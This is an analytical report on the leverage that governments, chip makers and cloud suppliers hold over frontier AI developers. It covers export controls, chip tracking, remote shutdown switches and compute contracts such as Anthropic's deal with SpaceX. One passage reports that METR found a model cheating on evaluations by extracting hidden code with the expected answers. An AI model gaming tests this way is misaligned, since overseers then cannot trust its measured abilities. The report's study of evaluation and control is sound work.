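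Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology of 2026 were eerily accurate, but that his predictions about its social effects mostly got even the direction wrong. This record is a problem for governments, investors and compute suppliers because their power depends on how society reacts as well as on what the models can do.

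### Signs that outsiders can watch

One sign is how much research AI does without people. Anthropic's own estimate from September is that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). None of the work measured was fully autonomous (EconoTimes, 2026, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*). The number of hours agents work is a poorer guide. At Anthropic it passed human hours in March 2026, but Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for people. If that waiting time fell sharply and the work remained good, the company would depend much less on its staff.

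Another sign is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In METR's original 2025 chart, this length doubled about every seven months. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months, but the tests have become harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tried with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, updates METR's measurements with new tests that include much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*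 (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. An AI that could do such work well would be a stronger sign of independence than one that completes longer coding tasks.

Outsiders also need to know how far a developer's internal models are ahead of its released ones. Public models alone could understate how much progress has accelerated. METR's estimate for Anthropic rose from about 1.7 times the earlier pace to 1.9 times when it included unreleased models. Forethought noted in 2025 that companies use models internally for months before releasing them, and that no rule required them to disclose what those models could do. An outsider that waits for public proof may therefore get it months late. Even outside evaluations depend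 on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI had to approve METR's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's (2026) summary on Claude Opus 5.5.

The developers' lead over each other is easier to track, at least for released models. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index of model performance, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes this as the lead changing hands again. Close competition makes it less likely that one company will overpower everyone else. But the same article reports that OpenAI offers its most capable security model only to customers it has approved, so a public ranking may not reflect the abilities that matter most for resisting force. Close rivals could also all stop needing their investors and customers at about the same time. Forethought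 still sees a serious risk of a coup when several companies have similar capabilities.

### Whether a later promise is worth anything

A developer that can fund itself, or whose AI does its research, still has offices, bank accounts and data centres that a court can reach. Forethought says that resisting force would require AI far more advanced than what existed in 2025. Slow enforcement could become a problem sooner. If a court takes two years to decide whether a developer broke a promise about a model, the developer may have replaced the model several times by then.

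Forethought also gives reasons to think some promises would survive. One party often cannot change a safeguard alone, as when a government buys AI on terms set partly by the seller, and other powerful people may defend a rule that protects them. Some leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even imperfect safeguards could stop them. But Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. People who want early action can accept all this and still prefer safeguards controlled by several parties over one company's promise.

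Kokotajlo also still sees a role for governments. He and his co-authors have since published *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence, which he discussed with Lawfare. In it, the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other so that neither feels it has to race. Governments would still need the power to make developers disclose their research. They would also have to keep their own promises, and Forethought warns against concentrating AI development in a single state project, where a president and a few officials could keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

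## Chip supply and export controls

An AI that does its own research still needs chips to run on, and very few companies can make the best ones. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the circuits of advanced AI chips on silicon, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. TSMC uses these machines to manufacture chips that other companies design. Memory makers supply the fast memory packaged with the processor. Nvidia and AMD design chips that they sell to many customers, while Broadcom helps large customers such as Google develop their own.

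| Stage | Main supplier | Who could supply a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Nobody for EUV; older machines can do some of the work less efficiently |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | Samsung and perhaps Intel, with much less capacity |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | The other two, if they have capacity to spare |
| Chip design | Nvidia | AMD for ready-made chips; Broadcom and a few others for custom ones |

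*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts TSMC's share of contract manufacturing for advanced chips at about 90% in 2020, with Samsung making the rest. It puts Nvidia's share of graphics processors for data centres at over 90%, which excludes other kinds of AI chip, such as Google's. Both figures are several years old, but newcomers cannot enter quickly. ASML's chipmaking machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

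The companies that are hardest to replace cannot easily single out one developer. If ASML stopped delivering machines, TSMC would keep making chips with its existing machines, and the eventual shortage would hurt all of TSMC's customers. TSMC could refuse to make Google's chips, but it could hardly stop OpenAI from getting Nvidia chips without also cutting off Nvidia's other customers. Nvidia can refuse a particular customer, but that customer can then try AMD or rent Nvidia chips from a cloud company. A government that wants to stop one developer therefore needs chip designers and cloud companies to cooperate. To slow down a whole country, it can also go to TSMC and ASML.

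### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control AI more effectively through compute than through data, algorithms or talent, and they give four reasons. Compute is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips in buildings that use a lot of power. It is excludable, because a chip is a physical object its owner can withhold, whereas anyone who has a model's files can copy them. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, its supply is concentrated in a few companies. Governments can use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets to build it and enforce their rules.

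Keeping chips from developers has turned out to be harder than it looked, because a developer can train a model on chips that it does not own or that are in another country. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an October 2026 estimate by a think tank, the Institute for Progress, that rented chips abroad supplied 24% of China's AI computing power. Large data centres are easy to find, but outsiders cannot see who is using them. Supply is still very concentrated at ASML and TSMC, although Chinese designers have been selling more chips at home. The feature of chips that governments have used most is that their computing power can be measured, and the United States now writes its chip rules in those units.

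Sastry and colleagues also warn that compute controls would miss dangerous models that need little computing power and would give countries a reason to develop their own chips. Controls could also put a lot of power in a few hands.

### Whom the export controls bind

The United States requires companies to get an export licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before sending AI chips above certain performance levels to certain countries or customers. The rules also cover many foreign-made chips, and still apply after someone builds such a chip into a foreign server.

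Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* traces the main restrictions on China to October 2022. A year later, Washington tightened the rules to stop Nvidia from selling chips it had designed to fall just below the limits. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licensing requirement worldwide, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the extension. It did not issue a replacement until November 2026. In the meantime, companies in Singapore and other countries could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese developers.

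The new rule restricts such rentals. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in China or other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule also applies to chips already installed, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Training a frontier model takes far more than 750 chips, so the limit should cover any large training run in one place. But because the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, a Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from many unconnected data centres,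 which would be more useful for serving customers than for training a large model.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS previously advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed new legislation. BIS (2026) announced the rule but attributed its text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign of disagreement within the government. This administration or a later one might enforce the rule less strictly.

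These controls hardly affect American developers, because the rules depend on a chip's destination and the location of its user's headquarters. A California company that builds a data centre in Texas isn't exporting anything. The November rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule exempts recipients with headquarters in the United States, subject to monthly reports.

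Some of the rules even help American developers. In January 2026 BIS set conditions for selling H200s to China (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay any American order, and that China will get no more than half as many of the chips as American customers have received. Mint reports that American companies may get the chips that Malaysian data centres can no longer rent to Chinese ones. These rules show how a government can attach conditions to chips, but using such conditions to press OpenAI or Anthropic at home would probably require a different law.

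### What both governments allow

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, but Chinese alternatives do not yet match all its capabilities. The United States barred its sale to China until late 2025, when President Trump agreed to allow sales to approved customers. BIS then began to consider applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The chips must pass through the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25% tariff. According to Reuters, officials approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

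Beijing let in far fewer H200s than American licences allowed. The licences allowed each company up to 100,000, though most had to stay outside the mainland, James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials had reportedly told developers in the summer that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should run finished models mainly on Chinese processors.

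On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, after selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips there the previous quarter. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In early December Nvidia was still telling investors not to expect any revenue from China.

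China is accepting a shortage now to have a better fallback in later bargaining. The shortage is expensive. By the end of October, sellers on mainland China's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Beijing can also press Washington, because American industry needs Chinese minerals. It had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and then suspended the ban, but NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the suspension was due to end in late November. Washington therefore has to consider possible retaliation when it plans each new chip restriction.

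### Would Nvidia refuse a customer?

While computing power is scarce, Nvidia, like a cloud company, can refuse a customer without losing much revenue. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. But The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress said total revenue would not suffer because so many customers were waiting for newer chips. If she is right, Nvidia can credibly threaten to sell a developer's chips to someone else.

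Nvidia has less reason to use this power. It makes money by selling to as many customers as possible, and it has lobbied for permission to do so. It once asked to sell China its advanced Blackwell chips (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). In 2025 it led a campaign against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips. Senator Jim Banks, who championed the bill, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Nvidia also owns shares in some developers, so it could lose money on those shares if it cut them off. Competition authorities might also take an interest if a dominant supplier refused particular customers.

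Nvidia has responded more to political pressure than to its own concern about where its chips end up. In November 2026, while lawmakers were asking how its chips reached China, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal and returned 11 days later. At the end of that month, Nvidia said it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that checks the identity and location of its chips. Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026) describes this as a change for Huang, who had spent years lobbying against strict controls. A government that wants Nvidia to press developers on safety will therefore probably have to press Nvidia first.

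### Chips that report where they are

Congress may soon make location checks compulsory for exported chips. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips abroad to have a mechanism for detecting smuggling. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes two related bills: the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the Match Act, which would compel American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill, but neither chamber had yet passed the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three bills had a good chance of becoming law.

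The location checks could be quite simple. In one method, a server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than about 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. A single server can show only that the chip is within that distance, so the check works better with several.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account to reporters. Nvidia's own tool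 is better evidence that tracking is possible, since it already monitors more than 100,000 processors. But customers who agree to run the tool may be easier to track than smugglers trying to defeat it.

The version of the bill that a House committee approved in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose the method, and the department could settle for periodic inspections. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that a smuggler could move chips before a scheduled visit. The committee's version would also give the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

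Knowing where a chip is would not let anyone control what it does. Sastry and colleagues discuss more ambitious designs, such as chips that can connect to only a limited number of others and chips that a regulator could disable remotely. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. They wrote in 2024 that some compute policies were in trials while others still needed basic research. The Chip Security Act concerns smuggling and covers only chips abroad, so it would give nobody control over training runs in the United States.

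A remote switch would be much more powerful than an export ban because it would work on chips a developer already has. It would also be easier to abuse. A government could use it against a company that criticized it, and a hacker who obtained the keys could shut down hospitals' systems along with a dangerous model. Giving parts of the key to several independent parties would reduce both risks, but any one of them might then be able to block an urgent shutdown. A switch would not affect older chips, so a developer could keep using those for years.

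### How a developer falls behind without new chips

Suppose a government or supplier stops all new chips from reaching one developer, but the chips it already has keep running. Assume that without the cut-off its training compute would grow fivefold a year, and that better algorithms would make each unit of compute three times as effective every year. Egan (2025) reports in *Global Compute and National Security* that better algorithms halve the compute needed to train an equally capable model about every eight months, which makes each unit about 2.8 times as effective after a year.

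Multiplying the two rates gives a developer's effective training power. On trend, this grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year. Without new chips, it grows only three times a year. After *t* years, the gap is therefore

15^*t* ÷ 3^*t* = 5^*t*.

| Time since the cut-off | Effective power on trend | Without new chips | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.9 times the start | 1.7 times the start | 2.2 times |
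| 1 year | 15 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| 2 years | 225 times | 9 times | 25 times |

After six months without new chips, the developer's effective computing power is about 2.2 times behind trend, but still growing. It is at the level it would otherwise have reached after about two and a half months, so the developer has lost roughly three and a half months. The gap keeps widening, so later models are affected most. The speed of algorithmic progress does not affect the gap, as long as that speed is the same with and without new chips.

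The calculation depends on several other assumptions, and changing them alters the gap after six months:

- **No stockpile.** If the developer has enough spare chips to stay on trend for four months, the gap is only 1.3 times.
- **No other source of chips.** If smuggling, rented chips or substitutes still let it double its training compute each year, the gap is 1.6 times.
- **A fixed share of chips for training.** If it moves chips from customers to training and so doubles its training compute, the gap falls to 1.1 times, though it loses revenue.
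- **Unchanged research.** Researchers need chips to test new ideas. If the shortage slows algorithmic progress from threefold to twofold a year, the gap grows to 2.7 times.

AI that speeds up research could also make a cut-off less effective. If algorithmic progress doubled from threefold to sixfold a year, a developer without new chips would improve 2.4-fold in six months instead of 1.7-fold. It would still be 2.2 times behind where it would be with new chips, but outsiders worried about what its models can do would have less time to act.

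Chips may be smuggled to China despite export controls. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, according to the Romanian article *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*. The authorities can be slow to react. They spent more than two years investigating whether the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the government did not put it on a trade blacklist until November 2026.

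Over several years, Chinese-made chips may weaken export controls more than smuggling does. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compares the chip bills to the satellite export restrictions he voted for in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts, and he expects Chinese chipmakers to do the same. He writes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, but he gives no source for these figures, and they don't show how powerful the chips are.

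The satellite comparison is weaker in one respect, because Beijing kept most H200s out even when Washington was willing to sell them, so looser American rules might not win back much of the Chinese market. Supporters of tighter controls would rather slow Chinese chipmakers by denying them chipmaking equipment as well. This requires help from allies whose companies would lose sales. ASML, the Dutch equipment maker, expects about 20% of its revenue to come from China this year.

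An American developer that lost access to Nvidia's chips could design its own with Broadcom's help, but this usually takes years. It would still need memory makers, and TSMC or one of its few competitors to make the chips.

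## Cloud contracts, multiple suppliers and own hardware

Most frontier developers rent the chips they use, so a supplier's power over them depends heavily on their contract. A supplier locked into a ten-year contract usually cannot add a safety condition in year three, but one that can leave on 90 days' notice can reopen any term at any time.

### How to read a compute contract

| Term | What to look for | Who it favours |
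|---|---|---|
| Length | The date when the contract comes up for renewal | The supplier, as that date approaches, if capacity is scarce |
| Minimum payment | What the developer owes if it uses nothing | The supplier |
| Notice period | How soon each side can leave, and from what date | The side that can replace the other faster |
| Exclusivity | Whether the developer may buy elsewhere | The supplier |
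| Acceptable use | What the customer may not do, and whether the supplier can suspend service at once | The supplier |
| Hardware | Who keeps the machines after a break | The owner |

A minimum payment makes it expensive for a developer, even one that is free to buy elsewhere, to leave a cloud supplier. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in a draft prospectus, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon has similar terms.

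Acceptable-use terms can make a long contract much less secure than it looks. In January 2021 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, suspended the social network Parler about a day after warning it, saying Parler had failed to remove violent posts. A judge refused to order AWS to restore the service, and Parler needed about five weeks to get back online with another host. A frontier developer would have much more trouble moving, because it rents entire data centres.

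Outsiders seldom see these terms in full. American securities regulators asked SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, whether it had considered publishing its compute contract with Anthropic. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX justified not publishing it by citing the short notice period.

### Ninety days' notice

In May 2026 SpaceX, whose AI business trains the rival Grok models, agreed to rent computing power at its Memphis data centres, Colossus and Colossus II, to Anthropic. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) confirms these terms.

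The firm commitment was at most $7.5 billion, far less than $45 billion. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* explains that the notice period followed an initial three months, so each side was bound for only six months, at $1.25 billion a month. Musk wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", because SpaceX wanted to be able to take the chips back if it needed them.

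The two companies have since enlarged the deal. Anthropic may now pay up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The first periods, during which neither side can cancel, end in January and March 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) estimates that the contracts could end in late April and late June at the earliest, while Cape Fear Advisors puts the dates at early April and the end of May. On both estimates, Anthropic can count on the full capacity only until April 2027.

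The share of Anthropic's computing at risk depends on which of three totals the contract is compared with. Two come from Anthropic's amended prospectus, as reported in The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. The third is an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Compared with | Total | SpaceX's part | Share |
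|---|---|---|---|
| All of Anthropic's commitments | $895.4 billion | up to $120.5 billion | 13% |
| Its five largest compute deals, per year at full delivery | $103 billion | $37.2 billion | 36% |
| Payments due in the year to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | about $31 billion from December | 44% |

The 13% is misleading because much of the $895.4 billion is for capacity that Anthropic will not receive for years. A better estimate of SpaceX's share is a third to a little under half of Anthropic's compute spending in 2027. The 44% would be too high if the $69.8 billion leaves out payments that Anthropic could still cancel. SpaceX's share of the computing power may also be smaller than its share of the cost. Short-term compute costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts, according to Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating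 loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Ninety days is almost certainly too short to replace all of this. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. It can buy some capacity faster, and it used $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.7 billion a month. But that is little more than half of what it will be renting from SpaceX, and some of it may have come from SpaceX. More chips from Broadcom and the first from AMD are due in 2027, though Anthropic presumably already has plans for them.

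Anthropic could protect its customers from a loss of computing power by cutting research. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on paying customers and 7% on free users, which leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use. If Anthropic lost 40% of its computing power and kept serving everyone, the share left for that work would fall from 66% to 26% of the original total, a cut of about 60%. SpaceX can therefore put the most pressure on the work that worries many outsiders most.

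SpaceX would also lose a lot of money. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. In November an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting suggested that the contract would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back, but he expected the opposite. SpaceX could use the chips for Grok or rent them to others, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). Musk also says Google wants more of SpaceX's computing power.

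People who fear that those with power over AI developers will abuse it have reason to watch this contract. In February 2026 Musk called Claude "misanthropic and evil", accused it of hating several groups and told Anthropic to fix it. The reported terms include no demand about Claude's answers, but from early 2027 SpaceX could make such a demand and give notice to end the contract if Anthropic refused.

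### What Anthropic has promised to whom

Anthropic's other large suppliers have much firmer contracts. The table is based on Tom's Hardware, but its figure for Google is updated from the prospectus as amended on 2 November. TPUs are AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom, and Trainium is Amazon's own AI chip.

| Supplier | Main hardware | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
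| Broadcom | TPUs, on lease | about $161.2 billion | five years per lease | Only on default |
| Google | TPUs | about $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | at least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | at least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
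| Nscale | Nvidia | up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only for a serious breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | Nvidia | about $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |
| AMD | AMD | expected to exceed $20 billion | not stated | Only if AMD seriously breaks the contract |

Press totals for Anthropic's commitments range from about $518 billion to over $900 billion because they count different things. The lowest comes from a September draft of the prospectus and covers six partners. Anthropic would owe about 80% of it even if it used none of the capacity. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reaches $542–567 billion by adding $417 billion of agreements and $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026) reaches $750 billion by counting more than $600 billion under contract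 and up to $150 billion still under negotiation in October. Tom's Hardware gets $782–807 billion by adding up the deals that Anthropic names, although the figures for these deals are a mix of minimums, maximums and estimates.

Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion also includes agreements that the prospectus doesn't describe individually. By 10 November the total had risen to $900.9 billion. The total excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion of future TPU capacity and the AMD deal, since neither has a fixed price. With those included, Anthropic expects to spend more than $1 trillion. Only about half of the $895.4 billion is due before the end of 2030, and some of the rest isn't due until 2045.

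These contracts also limit the suppliers. Broadcom cannot cancel its leases unless Anthropic defaults, so it has little power to demand anything new while Anthropic pays. Google and Amazon may have more power, since Anthropic warns investors that outside suppliers could curtail, reprice or terminate its access to compute. But the best time for either to ask for a safety condition was before it signed. Suppliers will have another chance when Anthropic makes its next large purchase, probably soon, since Anthropic says demand exceeds the computing power it can get.

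### Why several suppliers are weaker than one

Multi-sourcing means buying the same input from several suppliers so that no single supplier can stop the work. Suppose a developer needs 100 units of compute and buys 25 from each of four cloud companies, each of which could supply up to 30. If one company leaves, the other three can supply 90, so the developer loses 10. If two leave, the other two can supply 60, so it loses 40, four times as much. If all four leave, it loses all 100.

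The companies could therefore demand a great deal together but very little alone. They may struggle to agree, because each would gain customers if the others refused to serve the developer, and competition law may forbid such an agreement. A government could order all of them at once to stop serving the developer.

A shortage gives each supplier more power over the developer. If none of the four suppliers has spare capacity, the developer loses 25 units instead of 10 when one leaves. Anthropic is closer to this situation, since it says it has consistently had less compute than its customers want. SpaceX can threaten it mainly because nobody else has $3.1 billion a month worth of spare computing power.

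Anthropic also has fewer independent suppliers than it appears to. SpaceX, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda all rent it Nvidia chips, under contracts worth up to about $251 billion in total, and the Google and Broadcom contracts both depend on Google's technology. If Nvidia stopped supplying its chips, each of the four companies could do little to make up for capacity lost at the others.

Switching between types of chip requires compatible software. Engineers tune a model's code to a particular chip, and a developer that has used only Nvidia's may need months to get good results from Google's TPUs. Anthropic has already done much of this work. Its software distributes its workloads across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so it can start using any of these chips it buys sooner than a developer whose software supports only one kind.

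A developer with its own hardware still needs buildings and electricity. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) reports that in July 2026 the data-centre company TeraWulf disclosed a 20-year lease to Anthropic of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery from late 2027 to early 2028. That is a wait of about a year and a half, even with the site and customer settled. Existing data centres are quicker to rent but may not work well together. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of slow connections and mismatched chips, and rented it to Anthropic.

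### How OpenAI left Microsoft's exclusive contract

OpenAI went from one supplier to many in about two years. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. This gave Microsoft some influence over OpenAI's growth, because OpenAI could not simply use another provider when Microsoft added capacity too slowly. In 2024, OpenAI began using Oracle's data centres under an arrangement that included Microsoft.

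In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy from others only if Microsoft declined the business. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right too, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. A 2026 revision also let OpenAI sell its products through other cloud companies.

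By then OpenAI had lined up other suppliers. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) lists agreements with Oracle, AMD (six gigawatts of computing power) and Nvidia (ten gigawatts). In November 2025 OpenAI added a $38 billion contract with Amazon. However, OpenAI could not run models on the planned gigawatts until the sites were built.

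Microsoft effectively gave up control over OpenAI's purchases in return for a very large order. This made commercial sense, since Microsoft could hardly have met all of OpenAI's demand itself, and OpenAI would have looked for a way out if Microsoft had held it back. But Microsoft can no longer block OpenAI's expansion by refusing to build, and anyone else who accepts money for a veto over a developer gives up power in the same way.

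OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft fell much more slowly than its contracts changed. Cape Fear Advisors, relying on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts, writes that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Anyone who looked only at the new agreements would have underestimated Microsoft's power that year.

### Building instead of renting

Vertical integration frees a developer from one supplier but may make it depend on others. In October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans to install ten gigawatts of AI chips designed by OpenAI, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. These chips would make OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia and AMD but more dependent on Broadcom.

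Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure plan, has a similar limit. According to CNA, OpenAI shares the costs with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. OpenAI gets more influence over what is built and where, but if a partner drops out, OpenAI has to find the money or build less.

Anthropic has adopted an arrangement between cloud rental and ownership, which it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners provide the land and electricity and run the data centre, while Anthropic leases the chips itself. It therefore doesn't depend on a cloud company that sells competing models for access to those chips. But it still doesn't own them, and CNA's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports Anthropic's warning that certain defaults could make much of its lease debt due immediately. That might give a lender the kind of power that a cloud company had before.

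Musk's AI business went further and built its own data center, Colossus. SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity running by the end of September 2026, and Musk expects to add about 10 gigawatts in 2027. No cloud company can shut this capacity off, though SpaceX still buys its chips from Nvidia. Owning it was also expensive. SpaceX's AI segment lost $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, and the company came to rely on income from renting capacity to rivals.

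Google comes closest to supplying its own computing power, but it still rents some from SpaceX for $920 million a month and can end the deal on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). It probably rents because demand is growing faster than it can build. Google could drop SpaceX with some delay to its plans, so SpaceX has much less leverage over Google than over Anthropic. Self-supply therefore removes most of a cloud company's power over a developer, but some remains as long as computing power is scarce.

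### When the supplier is the weaker side

A supplier that has borrowed heavily to serve one developer may be unable to refuse that developer's demands. Anthropic is expected to become the largest customer of Broadcom's AI chip business in 2027. To win that business, Broadcom agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion and to protect other lenders from part of their losses.

A $63 billion deal from October 2026 shows the risk. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom must make up the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and what the equipment sells for, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Suppose $50 billion is outstanding and the equipment sells for $15 billion. Broadcom would owe

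0.725 × $50 billion − $15 billion = $21.25 billion.

The bill could reach about $43 billion if the equipment were worth nothing. A credit-rating specialist quoted by UA.News considers TPUs riskier to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. If Broadcom threatened to ruin Anthropic over a safety dispute, it would also be threatening its own finances.

Oracle, which is borrowing money and issuing new shares to build data centers for OpenAI, runs a similar risk. If demand for computing collapsed, OpenAI could press Oracle to lower the rent.

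However, a developer that drives a weak supplier towards bankruptcy may end up without machines. Anthropic warns that it might not receive capacity it has contracted for if its partners cannot raise the money to buy chips. A weak supplier can therefore resist cuts that would ruin it, but it has little chance of adding demands of its own.

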